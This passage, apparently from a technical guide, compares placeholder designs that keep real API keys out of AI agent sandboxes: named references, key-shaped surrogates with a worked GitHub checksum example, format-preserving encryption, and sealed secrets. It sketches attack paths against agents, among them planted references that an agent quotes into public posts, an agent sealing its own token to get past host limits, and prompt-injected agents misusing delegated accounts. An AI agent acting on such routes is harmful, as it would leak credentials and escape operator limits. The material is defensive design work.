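The dollar sign causes trouble only when someone copies the reference. If a command contains `$OPENAI_API_KEY`, the shell inserts the text `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY` and doesn't expand it again. But if the model pastes `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY` into a double-quoted string in a command, the shell looks for a variable of that name, normally finds none, and substitutes an empty string. References in E2B's and Blaxel's network rules don't pass through the agent's shell, so their punctuation matters less.

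### What a readable name makes easier

microsandbox's developers considered an opaque token and chose a readable one. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* argues that a name in a log, stack trace or exported transcript shows at a glance which secret it stands for, so nobody investigating an incident needs a table to decode it. The text is also the same in every run, so tests that compare output with a saved copy keep passing.

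A proxy that uses random placeholders can still name the secret in its own log. sproxy puts random handles in environment variables, but its audit log identifies the secret, for example as `secret:GITHUB_TOKEN` in the entry for a blocked request. The proxy can't translate handles in a crash report, in a trace that the agent program sends elsewhere, or in the text the model reads, so only a readable placeholder identifies the secret there.

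Names also let an operator rotate a secret (replace it with a new one) without changing anything in the sandbox. In E2B, the operator calls `Secret.update` with the new value, and running sandboxes use it from their next request. Random placeholders also allow this if the proxy keeps a table of them, but sealed secrets don't, because they contain the old value. Unlike random placeholders, names don't require the proxy to preserve a table. A proxy that restarts with the same configuration can resolve the same names, and a configuration file saved in a sandbox image still works in the next sandbox.

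The drawback is that a name keeps working when the secret behind it changes. E2B warns that if an operator deletes a secret and creates another with the same name, matching requests use the new one. If the new `stripe_api_key` belonged to a different Stripe account, running sandboxes would charge customers through that account without an error. E2B also gives each secret a permanent `sec_` identifier, but E2B's markers refer to the name. Operators should therefore reuse a name only for a new key to the same account with the same purpose.

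A fixed grammar makes many typing errors detectable. If a model writes `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKN`, the prefix is intact, so the proxy can recognise a reference to a secret that doesn't exist and report the wrong name. If the mistake is in the prefix, the proxy can't recognise the text as a reference. A typing error can also produce another valid name, such as `STRIPE_KEY_2` instead of `STRIPE_KEY_1`, so more distinct names like `STRIPE_KEY_TEST` and `STRIPE_KEY_LIVE` are safer. E2B checks whether a secret exists only when a request arrives, so a sandbox can start normally with a misspelled name in its rules. The operator can call `Secret.exists` beforehand to catch this.

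Finally, a named reference doesn't look like a key. OpenShell's draft design describes key-shaped placeholders as a security trade-off and recommends them only when a library's format check requires them. If the sandbox contains only named references, the operator can search it for `ghp_` or `xoxb-` and investigate any match as a possible real key. If it also contains key-shaped placeholders, someone has to sort them from the real keys. Tools that stop developers from committing keys are also less likely to block an agent's commit because a file contains a named reference.

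### What a name costs

The main drawback is that a named reference starts with its own prefix, so it fails any client-side format check that expects a service's prefix, as in the Slack case. The operator can't fix this by choosing a different name.

Named placeholders also reveal which secrets exist, as microsandbox acknowledges about its own. Inside the sandbox this reveals little, since anyone who can read a variable's value can usually read its name too. It matters more when the agent sends the value without the variable's name, for example in a header to an attacker's server. The attacker would learn almost nothing from a random string, but could infer from `$MSB_STRIPE_KEY` that the agent can use a Stripe account and is worth attacking again.

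microsandbox's answer is to block requests that carry a placeholder to an unknown host. However, its own example of an agent that sends session traces to a trace store lets placeholders through, so whoever can read the store can read the names. Operators can limit the damage by leaving customers, projects and internal systems out of the names. `STRIPE_KEY` reveals much less than `ACME_MERGER_STRIPE_KEY`.

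### Who may use a name

Anyone who knows the convention can write a valid reference. In OpenShell this does no harm by itself, because the proxy decides which secrets a sandbox can use before it considers the reference. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the operator attaches stored sets of credentials, called providers, when creating a sandbox and can't add more while it runs. If the operator has attached GitHub but not Stripe, a program can write `openshell:resolve:env:STRIPE_KEY`, but the proxy has no Stripe key to supply. Writing `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN` lets the program use a token that every program in the sandbox could already use.

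Sample code from Cloudflare (2026) identifies the caller in the same way, without any placeholder. When a sandbox contacts an internal code-hosting service, a function outside the sandbox uses the sandbox's container ID to look up the key, then adds the key to the request. The platform supplies that ID, so the agent can't get another sandbox's key by changing its request.

The sandbox is then the smallest unit that can have its own permissions. A malicious package can use every attached secret by name, even if the agent program removed the variables before starting the package. An operator who wants to keep a deployment key away from the project's tests has to run them in a separate sandbox.

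If several agents share one proxy and it doesn't identify them, any agent can use another's secret by writing that secret's name. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for a caller who lacks it. The operator can require each caller to log in to the proxy, or use random placeholders and treat possession of one as permission. Readable names are unsuitable for the second design because anyone who guesses a placeholder gets access.

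Varlock's guide for E2B uses the first approach. The proxy runs outside the agent's sandbox, and the agent's environment includes a `VARLOCK_PROXY_TOKEN`, which the guide's setup keeps out of process listings and command logs. This token is a real bearer credential for the proxy. Anyone who stole it could use the secrets from another machine if they could reach the proxy and knew the placeholders. If the placeholders were readable names, a thief could guess them.

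As with any placeholder, the proxy must also limit each secret to named hosts. BoxLite's *Inject secrets and harden a box* warns that a secret with an empty host list has no such limit, and the list is empty by default.

Neither precaution prevents an outsider from planting a reference in text that the agent repeats. Suppose someone writes `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN` in a bug report, and the agent quotes the report in a public GitHub comment. The request comes from the right sandbox and goes to a permitted host. If the operator has enabled substitution in request bodies for that host, the proxy could publish the real token. The attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model, because agents routinely quote bug reports. With a random placeholder, the attacker would first have to learn the string or get the agent to insert it. An operator who uses named references should keep body substitution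 off for any service where the agent posts text.

### Handles that exist only inside a tool or runtime

Some systems avoid planted references by never searching the request text for names. Instead, the agent's code passes a name as an argument to a tool or language runtime, and the software behind it adds the credential. Mentioning the name in a comment therefore doesn't insert the credential. However, ordinary client libraries and command-line tools can't use these names unless the runtime also intercepts their requests.

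In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a system of this kind made by their own company. The agent's code receives the identifier of a connector, a stored record that contains a service's address and credential. When the code calls that address, the vault adds the credential without exposing it to the code.

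The authors ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox on 27 September 2026. Each used a single connector and a set of probes whose expected results they had fixed in advance. In the GitHub experiment, a request without an `Authorization` header returned status 200 and the account's identity, which showed that the vault had authenticated the request. They needed this success as a control, because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing.

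They then looked for the credential in places where it shouldn't be. They found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or at 12 common locations for credential files. Three services that repeat requests back to the sender returned no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated while the GitHub connector was attached. Requests to two addresses that normally supply credentials to programs on cloud machines timed out after six seconds. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

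The other connector, for the economic data service FRED, failed because the vault put the key in an `Authorization` header. FRED requires it in a query parameter called `api_key`, so it returned status 400. The study scored connector function separately from security, so this failure doesn't count against the 16 successes. The failure shows a practical difference between handles and text references. With a connector, the operator has to know where each service requires its key. A FRED client given `openshell:resolve:env:FRED_API_KEY` would put that text in the query string itself, and the proxy would replace it there.

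Kenney and colleagues tested their own product in their own account, with connectors configured for that account, and they describe the sample as small and purposive. They didn't test redirects, a compromised destination or OAuth token refresh, and they didn't verify encryption, separation between customers or the completeness of audit logs. No probe tried to use a connector that the code hadn't received, which is the most important case for named references. The results are good evidence that the code couldn't read its own credential in the places tested, but they don't establish that it couldn't use someone else's.

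*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) builds the handle into a programming language for agents. A Turn program requests access with `grant identity::oauth("stripe")` and receives a value of type `Identity`. The program can't convert this value to text, write it to JSON or pass it to an output tool. When the program makes a web request with the handle, the host software reads the real token from an environment variable, `TURN_IDENTITY_STRIPE_TOKEN`, and adds the `Authorization` header. The program's memory contains only the provider's name, `stripe`.

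Four automated tests cover these claims, and all passed. Only two directly test secrecy. One printed the handle and got `<identity stripe>`, and the other inspected the program's memory and found the provider's name but no token. The third checked that Turn treats the handle as certain, which matters because the language attaches confidence scores to model output. The fourth checked that two grants for the same provider share no state.

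Kizito asks whether the protection holds against a hostile program, but none of the four tests includes an attack, such as sending a Stripe handle to the wrong host or requesting a provider that the program shouldn't use. Turn's standard library also has a module that lets programs with the right capability read environment variables, and the real tokens are in the host process's environment. A useful further test would check whether such a program can read `TURN_IDENTITY_STRIPE_TOKEN` directly.

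## Random values shaped like real keys

A format-preserving surrogate for a Slack bot token can begin with `xoxb-`, so it passes the format check that a named reference fails. The rest is random, and the proxy keeps a table that pairs each surrogate with its secret.

### Making a surrogate

An operator, or the proxy itself, can make a surrogate for most API keys in five steps:

1. Copy the public prefix, which is the part that every customer's key shares, such as `ghp_` or `xoxb-`.
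2. Count the remaining characters of a real key and note which characters the service uses.
3. Fill that length with new random characters from the same set.
4. If the format ends in a checksum, recompute it for the new characters.
5. Record in the proxy which secret the surrogate stands for and where the proxy may substitute it, then put the surrogate in the agent's environment variable.

The random characters should come from a cryptographic generator, such as Python's `secrets` module. Anyone who collects enough output from Python's `random` module can predict the rest, so an agent that saw many placeholders generated with it could work out the ones in other sandboxes.

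Some operators may prefer to compute the surrogate by hashing the real key, because the same key then always gives the same surrogate and the proxy can rebuild its table after a crash. This is reasonable for a long random token but dangerous for a password that a person chose, because anyone who reads the surrogate can hash likely passwords until one matches.

A few credentials contain parts that the client reads, so those parts can't be random. The library aiogram, for example, takes the bot's ID from the digits at the start of a Telegram token. If those digits are random, the bot starts normally but uses the wrong ID, so it may fail to recognise its own account in a group's member list. The ID is public, so the surrogate can include the real one. For a JWT, the operator can write an ordinary header, a payload with only the fields that the client reads, and random bytes in place of the signature.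 The expiry time should match the real token's, or the client will try to renew it at the wrong time. For a private key, the operator generates a new key of the same type and never registers its public half with the service.

Besides the two values, each entry in the proxy's table should list the permitted hosts, the substitution locations and the sandbox that may use the surrogate. The table also has to survive a restart, or every surrogate already in a sandbox becomes an unresolved placeholder.

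### A GitHub token, worked through

Until 2021, many GitHub tokens were 40 hexadecimal characters, the same format as the hashes Git uses to identify commits. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced a wider character set and a prefix for each type of token. Personal access tokens begin with `ghp_`, OAuth access tokens with `gho_`, and GitHub App tokens with `ghu_` or `ghs_`.

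According to GitHub's engineering post on the new format, 30 random characters follow the prefix. Each is one of 62 letters and digits, which gives 30 × log₂ 62, or about 178 bits of randomness. The last six characters hold a CRC32 checksum, a 32-bit number that any program can compute from the preceding text. GitHub writes it in Base62, which uses the same 62 characters as digits, and pads it with leading zeros if it is too short.

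A generator must also compute the checksum over the right characters and use the right digit order. *Base62 Token*, documentation for a JavaScript package that produces tokens in this style, specifies that the checksum covers only the 30 random characters, not the prefix, and that the digits run from 0 to 9, then A to Z, then a to z. *keyhog-scanner*, a Rust library that searches for leaked credentials, also computes the CRC32 over the first 30 characters after `ghp_`. It accepts only letters and digits there, so a surrogate with a second underscore would fail its test.

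For one set of random characters, the calculation goes like this:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Prefix | `ghp_` |
| 30 random characters | `7Kq2VxT9bLmR4sWcZ8nHdY3fGjP6uA` |
| CRC32 of the random characters | `0ded773f` in hexadecimal, or 233,666,367 |
| The same number in Base62 | `FoRIN` |
| Padded to six characters | `0FoRIN` |

The Base62 step works like any change of number base. 233,666,367 equals 15 × 62⁴ + 50 × 62³ + 27 × 62² + 18 × 62 + 23, and the digits for 15, 50, 27, 18 and 23 are F, o, R, I and N. The prefix, random part and checksum together make 40 characters, the same length as the old tokens. A short Python function does all of this:

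```python
import secrets, string, zlib

BASE62 = string.digits + string.ascii_uppercase + string.ascii_lowercase

def github_surrogate():
    body = "".join(secrets.choice(BASE62) for _ in range(30))
    number = zlib.crc32(body.encode())
    checksum = ""
    for _ in range(6):
        number, digit = divmod(number, 62)
        checksum = BASE62[digit] + checksum
    return "ghp_" + body + checksum
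```

With GitHub, however, an operator may do better to leave the checksum wrong. Ordinary GitHub clients don't check it, and scanners use it to recognise fake tokens such as surrogates. Only one of the 57 billion possible six-character endings is correct, so a random ending will almost certainly be wrong, and anyone who suspects a leak can calculate the checksum and see that the token isn't live. A correct checksum is useful only when a program in the sandbox tests it.

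The same function works for npm, the JavaScript package registry, if the prefix changes to `npm_`. GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format* describes tokens with the same 178 bits and six-character checksum. The function doesn't work for GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens, which begin with `github_pat_` and are much longer. GitHub also wrote in 2021 that it would increase the randomness of its tokens over time. An operator should therefore take the prefix and length from a token that GitHub has just issued, rather than assume 40 characters.

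### Four ways to choose the value

Step 3 asked for fresh random characters, but products and operators choose the value in other ways too:

| Method | Who does the work | What the proxy keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random for each session | The proxy, when a session starts | An entry for each secret in each session | Files from an old session contain dead values |
| Generated from a declared format | The operator describes the format once | An entry for each secret | The description may not match what the client checks |
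| Written by hand | The operator, for each secret | An entry for each secret | Easy to guess, and easy to use twice |
| Format-preserving encryption | The proxy, from the real key | One encryption key | Whoever gets that key can recover the real secret |

Because each session gets new random values, the surrogates in a transcript leaked from last month match nothing in the proxy's table. Each value also belongs to a single sandbox, so one found somewhere unexpected can be traced to its session. But if an agent saves its login to a configuration file and someone restores that file in a new sandbox, the proxy won't recognize the old surrogate, and the agent can't log in until something rewrites the file. The proxy also needs the key format for every service it supports.

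Varlock lets the operator give a configuration item a type, then generates a placeholder that fits it. The declaration `@type=string(startsWith=sk-, isLength=20)` produces a 20-character value beginning with `sk-`. For a web address, Varlock generates one that ends in `.invalid`, a domain ending that internet standards reserve so that it never leads to a real site. If the type doesn't provide enough detail, Varlock uses its generic placeholder, and it warns the operator if the proxy handles that secret.

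Declaring a key's format takes less work than maintaining a list of every service's format, but the placeholder will only be as realistic as the declaration. A placeholder with twenty characters and an `sk-` prefix will pass a library's check for `sk-`, but not a check for the length of a full OpenAI key, which is much longer.

An operator can also write the value by hand. In Varlock, an explicit placeholder always takes priority over a generated one, and the documentation's example is `sk_test_` followed by 26 zeros. Unlike random characters, the zeros show any developer that the key is fake. But every sandbox that follows the example has the same value, and anyone who has read the documentation can guess it, so it is a poor choice for a proxy that treats possession of the placeholder as permission. An operator with two Stripe accounts must also remember to write two different values. According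 to Varlock, every placeholder is unique to its item, but it is still worth testing what happens when someone pastes the same explicit value twice.

### Encrypting a key into its own format

Format-preserving encryption turns a string into another of the same length and alphabet, so a 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number. Ordinary encryption would turn a key into a longer block of bytes that no client library would accept. Payment companies use format-preserving encryption to protect card numbers in databases whose columns accept only values in that format. A proxy could use it to turn the 30 random characters of a GitHub token into 30 other characters, add the prefix and a new checksum, and give the result to the agent. When the agent sent this surrogate in a request, the proxy would decrypt it.

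The usual method splits the string into two halves and mixes them repeatedly. For example, 3752 splits into 37 and 52. A scrambling function combines the right half with a secret encryption key to produce a number, say 81. The method adds this to the left half and keeps the last two digits, so 37 + 81 gives 18. The halves then change places, and the next round starts with 52 and 18. Undoing the round requires the encryption key, which is needed to compute 81 from 52 again. Subtracting 81 from 18, wrapping around at 100, then recovers 37.

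FF1, the best-known version, runs ten such rounds and uses AES, the standard block cipher, as its scrambling function. For a GitHub token, each half would be 15 characters, which FF1 treats as a number in base 62. FF1 also accepts an input called a tweak, which doesn't have to be secret. If the proxy uses the sandbox's name as the tweak, the same token produces a different surrogate in every sandbox.

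NIST, the US standards agency, approved FF1 and a related method, FF3, in 2016. A year later the cryptographers Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay published an attack on FF3. NIST proposed a repaired version in 2019, but further attacks followed, and its draft revision of February 2025 dropped FF3 altogether. The draft keeps FF1 and requires the string to have at least a million possible values. The attacks work best on short strings, such as a few digits, so they matter little for API keys, since a 30-character token has about 6 × 10⁵³ possible values. Someone who chooses this approach should still use FF1, because software that follows the standard is likely to drop FF3.

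The stronger objection to making surrogates by encryption is that the encryption key can leak. Surrogates spread to places the operator doesn't control, including transcripts at the model provider, crash reports and log archives. If the proxy made them by encryption, a thief who later finds the key in an old backup can decrypt every copy they find, without access to the store that holds the real secrets. A random surrogate contains no information about the secret, so no key can recover the secret from it. Under either method, an intruder who takes over the running proxy gets the real secrets.

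Encryption has practical disadvantages too. An operator using a table can cancel one surrogate by deleting its entry, but an operator using encryption has to change the encryption key, replace the real secret, or keep a list of cancelled values, which is itself a table. Decryption also doesn't fail when the input is wrong, whereas a table lookup would find no match. Every string of 30 letters and digits decrypts to another such string, so if the model miscopies one character, the proxy produces a plausible but useless token and sends it to GitHub.

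The main benefit is that many proxies can share one encryption key instead of a table. Operators who want to avoid a shared table should first consider a sealed secret, which also needs no table but doesn't look like a key.

### Problems that come with the resemblance

The prefix of a real key often carries information that programs act on. Stripe keys that begin with `sk_test_` work with simulated payments, and those that begin with `sk_live_` move real money. Both go to the same host, `api.stripe.com`, and Stripe chooses the mode based on the key it receives. Suppose an operator copies Varlock's `sk_test_` example but stores a live key in the proxy. A test suite that runs only if the key begins with `sk_test_` would accept the surrogate, the proxy would attach the live key, and the tests would charge real customers. An agent that reads the variable could also mistake a real refund for a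 test.

The operator can prevent this by copying the real key's whole prefix, including the part that marks it as test or live, and by changing the surrogate whenever the secret changes from test to live. A tool that generates surrogates should take the prefix from the stored secret, not from documentation. A live-looking surrogate for a test key is less dangerous, because the same guard only stops a test suite that could safely have run.

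A surrogate of the wrong token type can cause a milder version of this problem. When GitHub's command-line tool reports whether the user is logged in, it expects a list of permissions for tokens that begin with `ghp_` or `gho_`, but not for other types. If a surrogate begins with `ghp_` but stands for an app's `ghs_` token, the tool may report missing permissions that the token doesn't need.

Some software rejects values that look like real keys. NemoClaw can also run Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, and stores Hermes's credentials in OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*, Hermes checks its configuration files and environment at startup and rejects raw values shaped like secrets. This check makes sense because those files should contain only references, so a key-shaped value is probably a leak. But it would probably also reject a surrogate that closely resembles a real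 key. If a client library in the same sandbox required a key-shaped value, no single placeholder would work for both programs.

Someone who finds a `ghp_` string in a log during an incident also can't tell by looking whether it is a real token that needs to be revoked. After a few false alarms, they may start to ignore real keys. OpenClaw's *Secret Placeholder Conventions*, which covers examples in documentation, advises writers to avoid prefixes that resemble live credentials and to use descriptive text such as `example-openai-key-not-real`. Documentation examples don't have to pass a client-side format check, but an operator whose library requires the `sk-` prefix can't follow this advice and may also have to deal with alarms from secret scanners.

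A compromise is to put a readable word inside the random part. A GitHub surrogate could begin with `ghp_PLACEHOLDER` and continue with 19 random characters before the checksum. It would have the right prefix, length and alphabet, and anyone could recognize it as a placeholder, but the remaining 113 random bits would still make it infeasible to guess. A hexadecimal key can't contain the word, but a run of zeros at the start gives a similar hint.

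### What OpenShell adopted

OpenShell's developers faced this choice in spring 2026, after Slack had failed with named references. On 27 April, in pull request 984, *feat(provider): per-credential custom placeholders and passthrough opt-in*, NVIDIA developer laitingsheng (2026) proposed two changes to how OpenShell supplies credentials. The changes would have laid the groundwork for NemoClaw's chat integrations.

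The first change let the operator set a placeholder for each credential, such as a value beginning with `xoxb-`. OpenShell would put that exact text in the agent's variable in place of `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`, and its proxy would look for the same text in headers and query parameters. This draft called key-shaped values a security trade-off and a last resort. With named references alone, nothing in the agent's process looks like a real key, and key-shaped placeholders remove that guarantee.

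The other change was passthrough, in which OpenShell puts the real secret in the variable and the proxy does nothing for that credential. The draft described this as a trade-off too, but it is a much larger one. The proposal included it for credentials that the agent's own process has to use. Slack, for example, can sign the requests it sends to a bot, and the bot needs the signing secret to check them. The bot checks these incoming messages inside the sandbox, so substituting secrets in outgoing requests can't help.

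On 1 May the author renamed the pull request and removed the custom placeholders. In *feat(provider): selective credential passthrough*, laitingsheng (2026) explained that passthrough alone covered all three kinds of failure: libraries that check the format, connections that the proxy can't rewrite, and credentials that the process uses for cryptography. Custom placeholders could be added later if a case justified them. OpenShell's commands would have marked and counted the passthrough credentials, making the exceptions easy to see. The author resubmitted the proposal in May as pull request 1355, with the same reasoning.

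Passthrough makes every one of those programs work, and one mechanism is simpler to build and maintain than two, but passthrough removes the protection. Slack's case needed only a placeholder that starts with five particular characters, whereas passthrough would have given the agent a bearer credential. No placeholder would work for a signing secret, so the argument for passthrough is strongest there.

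Another NVIDIA developer was meanwhile working on the connections that the proxy couldn't rewrite. ericksoa (2026), in *fix(sandbox): rewrite messaging credential placeholders*, which is pull request 1286, added substitution in WebSocket text messages and in request bodies, and stated that it did not implement passthrough. It also introduced a new form of placeholder, an alias that puts OpenShell's marker and the variable's name after a prefix. The example is `provider-OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-API_TOKEN`. On the same pattern, the placeholder for Slack would be:

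```
xoxb-OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-SLACK_BOT_TOKEN
```

OpenShell adopted this version. It was in the main code by mid-May, since laitingsheng had to merge the passthrough proposal, *feat(provider): selective credential passthrough*, with it. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* now lists the aliases beside the ordinary named reference. NVIDIA documents no passthrough option for stored credentials and states that the agent's process never sees real credential values. Its *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes only an opaque placeholder. A similarly named setting, `allow_uninspected_credentials`, permits traffic that the proxy can't read to a host that has credentials attached, but it doesn't put the real secret in the sandbox.

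The adopted alias is a named reference with a service's prefix. The proxy takes the real token's format from the stored secret, so it needs no special rules for Slack. One objection to key-shaped values was that they are hard to tell apart from real keys, but a search of the sandbox for `OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV` finds the aliases. An alias is easy to guess because it is a name, but OpenShell's proxy returns a 403 if a request's host, port and path don't match those the operator tied to the credential.

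An alias passes a prefix check but few other checks. It contains hyphens, and its length depends on the variable's name, so a program that requires 36 letters and digits after `ghp_` would reject it, as would aiogram. A client that tests the length or checksum would need a full surrogate, which OpenShell's documentation doesn't describe.

Varlock makes the opposite choice about defaults. It uses a key-shaped value whenever the operator has declared a suitable type, and its generic placeholder only as a last resort. It also has an option that OpenShell's developers left out. Writing `@proxy=passthrough` on an item gives the agent the real secret, which Varlock calls an escape hatch. The difference between the two products matters less than it seems, because the developers of both agree that a placeholder's shape matters only when a client checks it. Varlock's typed values work better with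 a library that checks more than a prefix, provided the operator declares the full format and keeps the mode in the prefix correct.

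## Sealed secrets that only the proxy can open

A sealed secret contains the real secret in encrypted form, so the proxy doesn't need a table to look it up, as it would with a surrogate. The proxy decrypts the secret, adds it to the request and keeps no record of it.

### Public-key sealing

The proxy uses public-key encryption, which involves a pair of keys. It publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a secret with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. An operator can therefore seal a Stripe key on a laptop that has never contacted the proxy, then give the result to a machine they don't trust. With ordinary encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who can seal a secret can also open it.

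Fly.io's Tokenizer uses a construction called a sealed box, from the cryptography library libsodium. It relies on Curve25519, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. A private key is a large number, and the matching public key is the result of adding a fixed point, G, to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to get back from the result to the number. If the proxy's private key is *p*, its public key is P = *p*G. Sealing a message takes four steps:

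1. The sealing program picks a new random number, *e*, and computes E = *e*G. This key pair serves for a single message.
2. It computes S = *e*P from its own private number and the proxy's public key.
3. It turns S into an encryption key, encrypts the message, and computes a 16-byte tag that depends on every byte of the result.
4. It outputs E, the tag and the encrypted message, and erases *e*.

The proxy multiplies the E it receives by its private key. Since *p*E = *pe*G = *e*P, it gets the same S and can decrypt the message. Someone who copies the box knows E and P but neither private number, so they can't compute S. If they change one byte, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

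The sealing program can't reopen the box either, because it has erased *e*. libsodium's *Sealed boxes* also points out that the recipient can verify that nobody altered the message but not who sent it. Anyone with the public key can seal a message, which causes a problem for Tokenizer, described below.

### From the payload to the finished request

The operator starts with a payload, a short piece of JSON that contains the token and the rules for using it. For a GitHub token, it could look like this:

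```
{
  "inject_processor": {"token": "ghp_<rest of the real token>"},
  "bearer_auth": {"digest": "<SHA-256 hash of the caller's password>"},
  "allowed_hosts": ["api.github.com"]
}
```

The first line makes the proxy write the token into a header. The second lets the proxy check the caller's password without keeping a list of passwords, and the third specifies the only host that may receive the token.

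The operator then encrypts the whole payload to the proxy's public key. The example in Tokenizer's README calls `RbNaCl::Boxes::Sealed`, the Ruby name for libsodium's sealed box. Fly.io wrote the proxy in Go. The `box` package for Go (2012) also implements sealed boxes and is compatible with libsodium, so programs in the two languages can exchange sealed secrets.

The client encodes the box in base64 and sends it in a header of its own:

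```
GET http://api.github.com/user HTTP/1.1
Proxy-Tokenizer: <sealed secret in base64>
Proxy-Authorization: Bearer <the caller's password>
```

The proxy decrypts the first header with its private key, which its configuration calls `OPEN_KEY`. It hashes the password and compares the result with the digest in the payload, then checks the destination against the list of hosts. If both checks pass, it writes `Authorization: Bearer` and the real token into the request. It also strips the two `Proxy-` headers, which pkg.go.dev (2023) lists as the ones the proxy filters, and forwards the request to GitHub over HTTPS. If the request contains no sealed secret, the proxy blocks it unless the operator has changed the default.

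The payload can also specify another header or format, such as `X-Stripe-Token` with the value `token=` followed by the secret. With other payload types, the proxy signs the request using HMAC or Amazon's SigV4. The sealed value is then the signing key, so the client never needs that key in usable form.

Tokenizer also closes the gap that Aembit's OAuth example left open, in which the client exchanged a placeholder for a real access token and kept that token in memory. With Tokenizer, the client sends its sealed Google service-account key to Google's login server through the proxy. The proxy decrypts the key, signs the login request and intercepts the reply. It seals the new access token into another box and returns this instead:

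```
{"sealed_token": "<sealed access token>", "expires_in": 3540, "token_type": "sealed"}
```

The client uses the new box for its calls to Google and repeats the exchange after about an hour. The proxy handles GitHub App keys and OAuth client secrets in the same way. If the proxy stored a mapping instead, it would have to add a table entry for every temporary token it issued. An ordinary OAuth library would still need changes, because it looks for an `access_token` field and wouldn't find one.

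Fly.io uses the same idea when people log in with Google. According to *Tokenized Tokens*, a second small program, SSOkenizer, carries out the login and gives the web application a sealed token, so the application never handles the real one.

### How long a sealed secret is

A sealed box is 48 bytes longer than its contents. MetamorphicCrypto, a cryptography package for the Elixir language, gives the layout as 32 bytes for the throwaway public key and 16 for the tag. Encryption also requires a nonce, a value that must not repeat under the same key, but both sides compute it from the two public keys, so the box doesn't have to include it. With base64's four characters for every three bytes, a payload of *n* bytes becomes 4 × ⌈(*n* + 48) / 3⌉ characters:

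| Payload | Bytes | Bytes after sealing | Base64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-character token alone | 40 | 88 | 120 |
| The GitHub payload above, without spaces | 180 | 228 | 304 |
| A payload of 200 bytes | 200 | 248 | 332 |
| A GitHub App's RSA private key, with its rules | about 1,900 | about 1,950 | about 2,600 |

Header size limits rarely matter for the first three. By default, Apache accepts 8,190 bytes in one header and nginx accepts 8 kilobytes, while Node.js allows 16 kilobytes for all the headers together. Small tools can be stricter. For example, the tunnelling program tnnl sets its maximum header size at 8,192 bytes. A sealed token fits easily within any of these limits, but a few sealed private keys may not. Tokenizer accepts several `Proxy-Tokenizer` headers in one request, and three sealed RSA keys would take up about 7,800 characters. A database column or form field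 that holds 255 characters has room for a sealed token alone, but not for one with rules.

Format checks in client libraries cause more trouble than header limits. A sealed secret is encoded in standard base64, which has no underscore, hyphen, colon or dot. Stripe's command-line tool requires underscores in a key, aiogram requires a colon and PyJWT requires dots, so all three would reject a sealed secret, as would any program that looks for Slack's `xoxb-` prefix. A purpose-built proxy could accept a sealed secret with `xoxb-` in front and remove the prefix before decrypting, but that would work only with clients that check nothing else.

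Line breaks can also damage the value. The README's example uses Ruby's `Base64.encode64`, which inserts a line break after every 60 characters, and HTTP libraries commonly reject a header that contains one. Ruby's `Base64.strict_encode64` doesn't add line breaks. If a language model has to retype a sealed secret, the secret's length also makes a copying error more likely.

### What the proxy no longer has to store

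*Tokenized Tokens* describes Tokenizer as stateless, meaning that it keeps no data from one request to the next. Its only lasting secret is a 32-byte private key. An operator can restart the proxy, or run ten copies of it in different regions, without a shared database. The web application stores each sealed token beside the customer's other data, so a thief who copies the database gets the tokens only in encrypted form. Any program with the public key can add a secret without access to the proxy.

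| | Sealed secret | Stored mapping |
|---|---|---|
| What the proxy needs | One private key | The real secrets, and names or a table to find them |
| Adding a secret | Encrypt it with the public key | Write to the store |
| Replacing a real secret | Seal the new one and update every holder | Change one entry |
| Cancelling one placeholder | Add it to a revocation list | Delete one entry |
| Where the rules are | Inside the encrypted value | In the proxy's configuration |

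The rules are sealed in the same payload as the secret, so the holder can't change them. An agent can't remove `api.github.com` or add its own server, because it can't decrypt the payload and any change invalidates the tag. Two sealed copies of the same GitHub token can have different rules, and the proxy needs no configuration for either.

Another design put the rules in the placeholder but left them readable. In *Building a stateless API proxy* on thea.codes, Thea Flowers described a proxy for the bots that manage Google's client libraries on GitHub. The example uses a 40-character hexadecimal GitHub token, a format GitHub began replacing in 2021, so the design probably predates Tokenizer. GitHub's permissions were too coarse for these bots. For example, permission to read Gists (short shared files) also allowed writing them. Flowers considered a database linking each bot's token to a real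 token and a list of permissions, but rejected it because of the cost and the delay on every request.

Her proxy instead encrypts the real token with an RSA public key and puts the result in a JWT, next to an unencrypted list of permissions. It signs the JWT with its private key. A bot sends its requests to the proxy's address, with the JWT in place of GitHub's token. The proxy verifies the signature, decrypts the real token, and checks the request against the permissions before forwarding it. The example JWT is about 900 characters, roughly three times the length of the sealed GitHub payload in the table above.

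Flowers' rules can be much more specific than Tokenizer's. Google's version matched the HTTP method and path of each request, so one bot could have a token that only reads Gists and another a token that only comments on proposed changes. Tokenizer's documented rules restrict only the host and the caller, so an agent with a sealed GitHub token can do anything on `api.github.com` that the real token allows.

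Flowers' proxy signs its tokens, so only someone with the private key can issue one, but Tokenizer can't tell who sealed a payload. An agent that learns Tokenizer's public key can seal a made-up token with a password it chose and no host list. Under the documented rules, Tokenizer should accept this token and forward the request anywhere, so its default block on requests without a sealed secret doesn't confine the agent. An attacker could also have the agent seal a token for the attacker's own GitHub account and use it to upload private code there. To prevent either attack, the operator needs a separate limit on Tokenizer's outgoing traffic.

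Some Tokenizer payloads also let the caller change settings sealed with the secret. For a Google service account, the caller can override the permissions and the user the account acts for. The README presents this as a convenience because one sealed key can serve many users. But if a company has authorised the account to act for all its staff, a prompt-injected agent could read any employee's mailbox, even if the operator sealed the key with a single user's address. The operator has to limit the account's access on Google's side.

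### Replay, revocation and rotation

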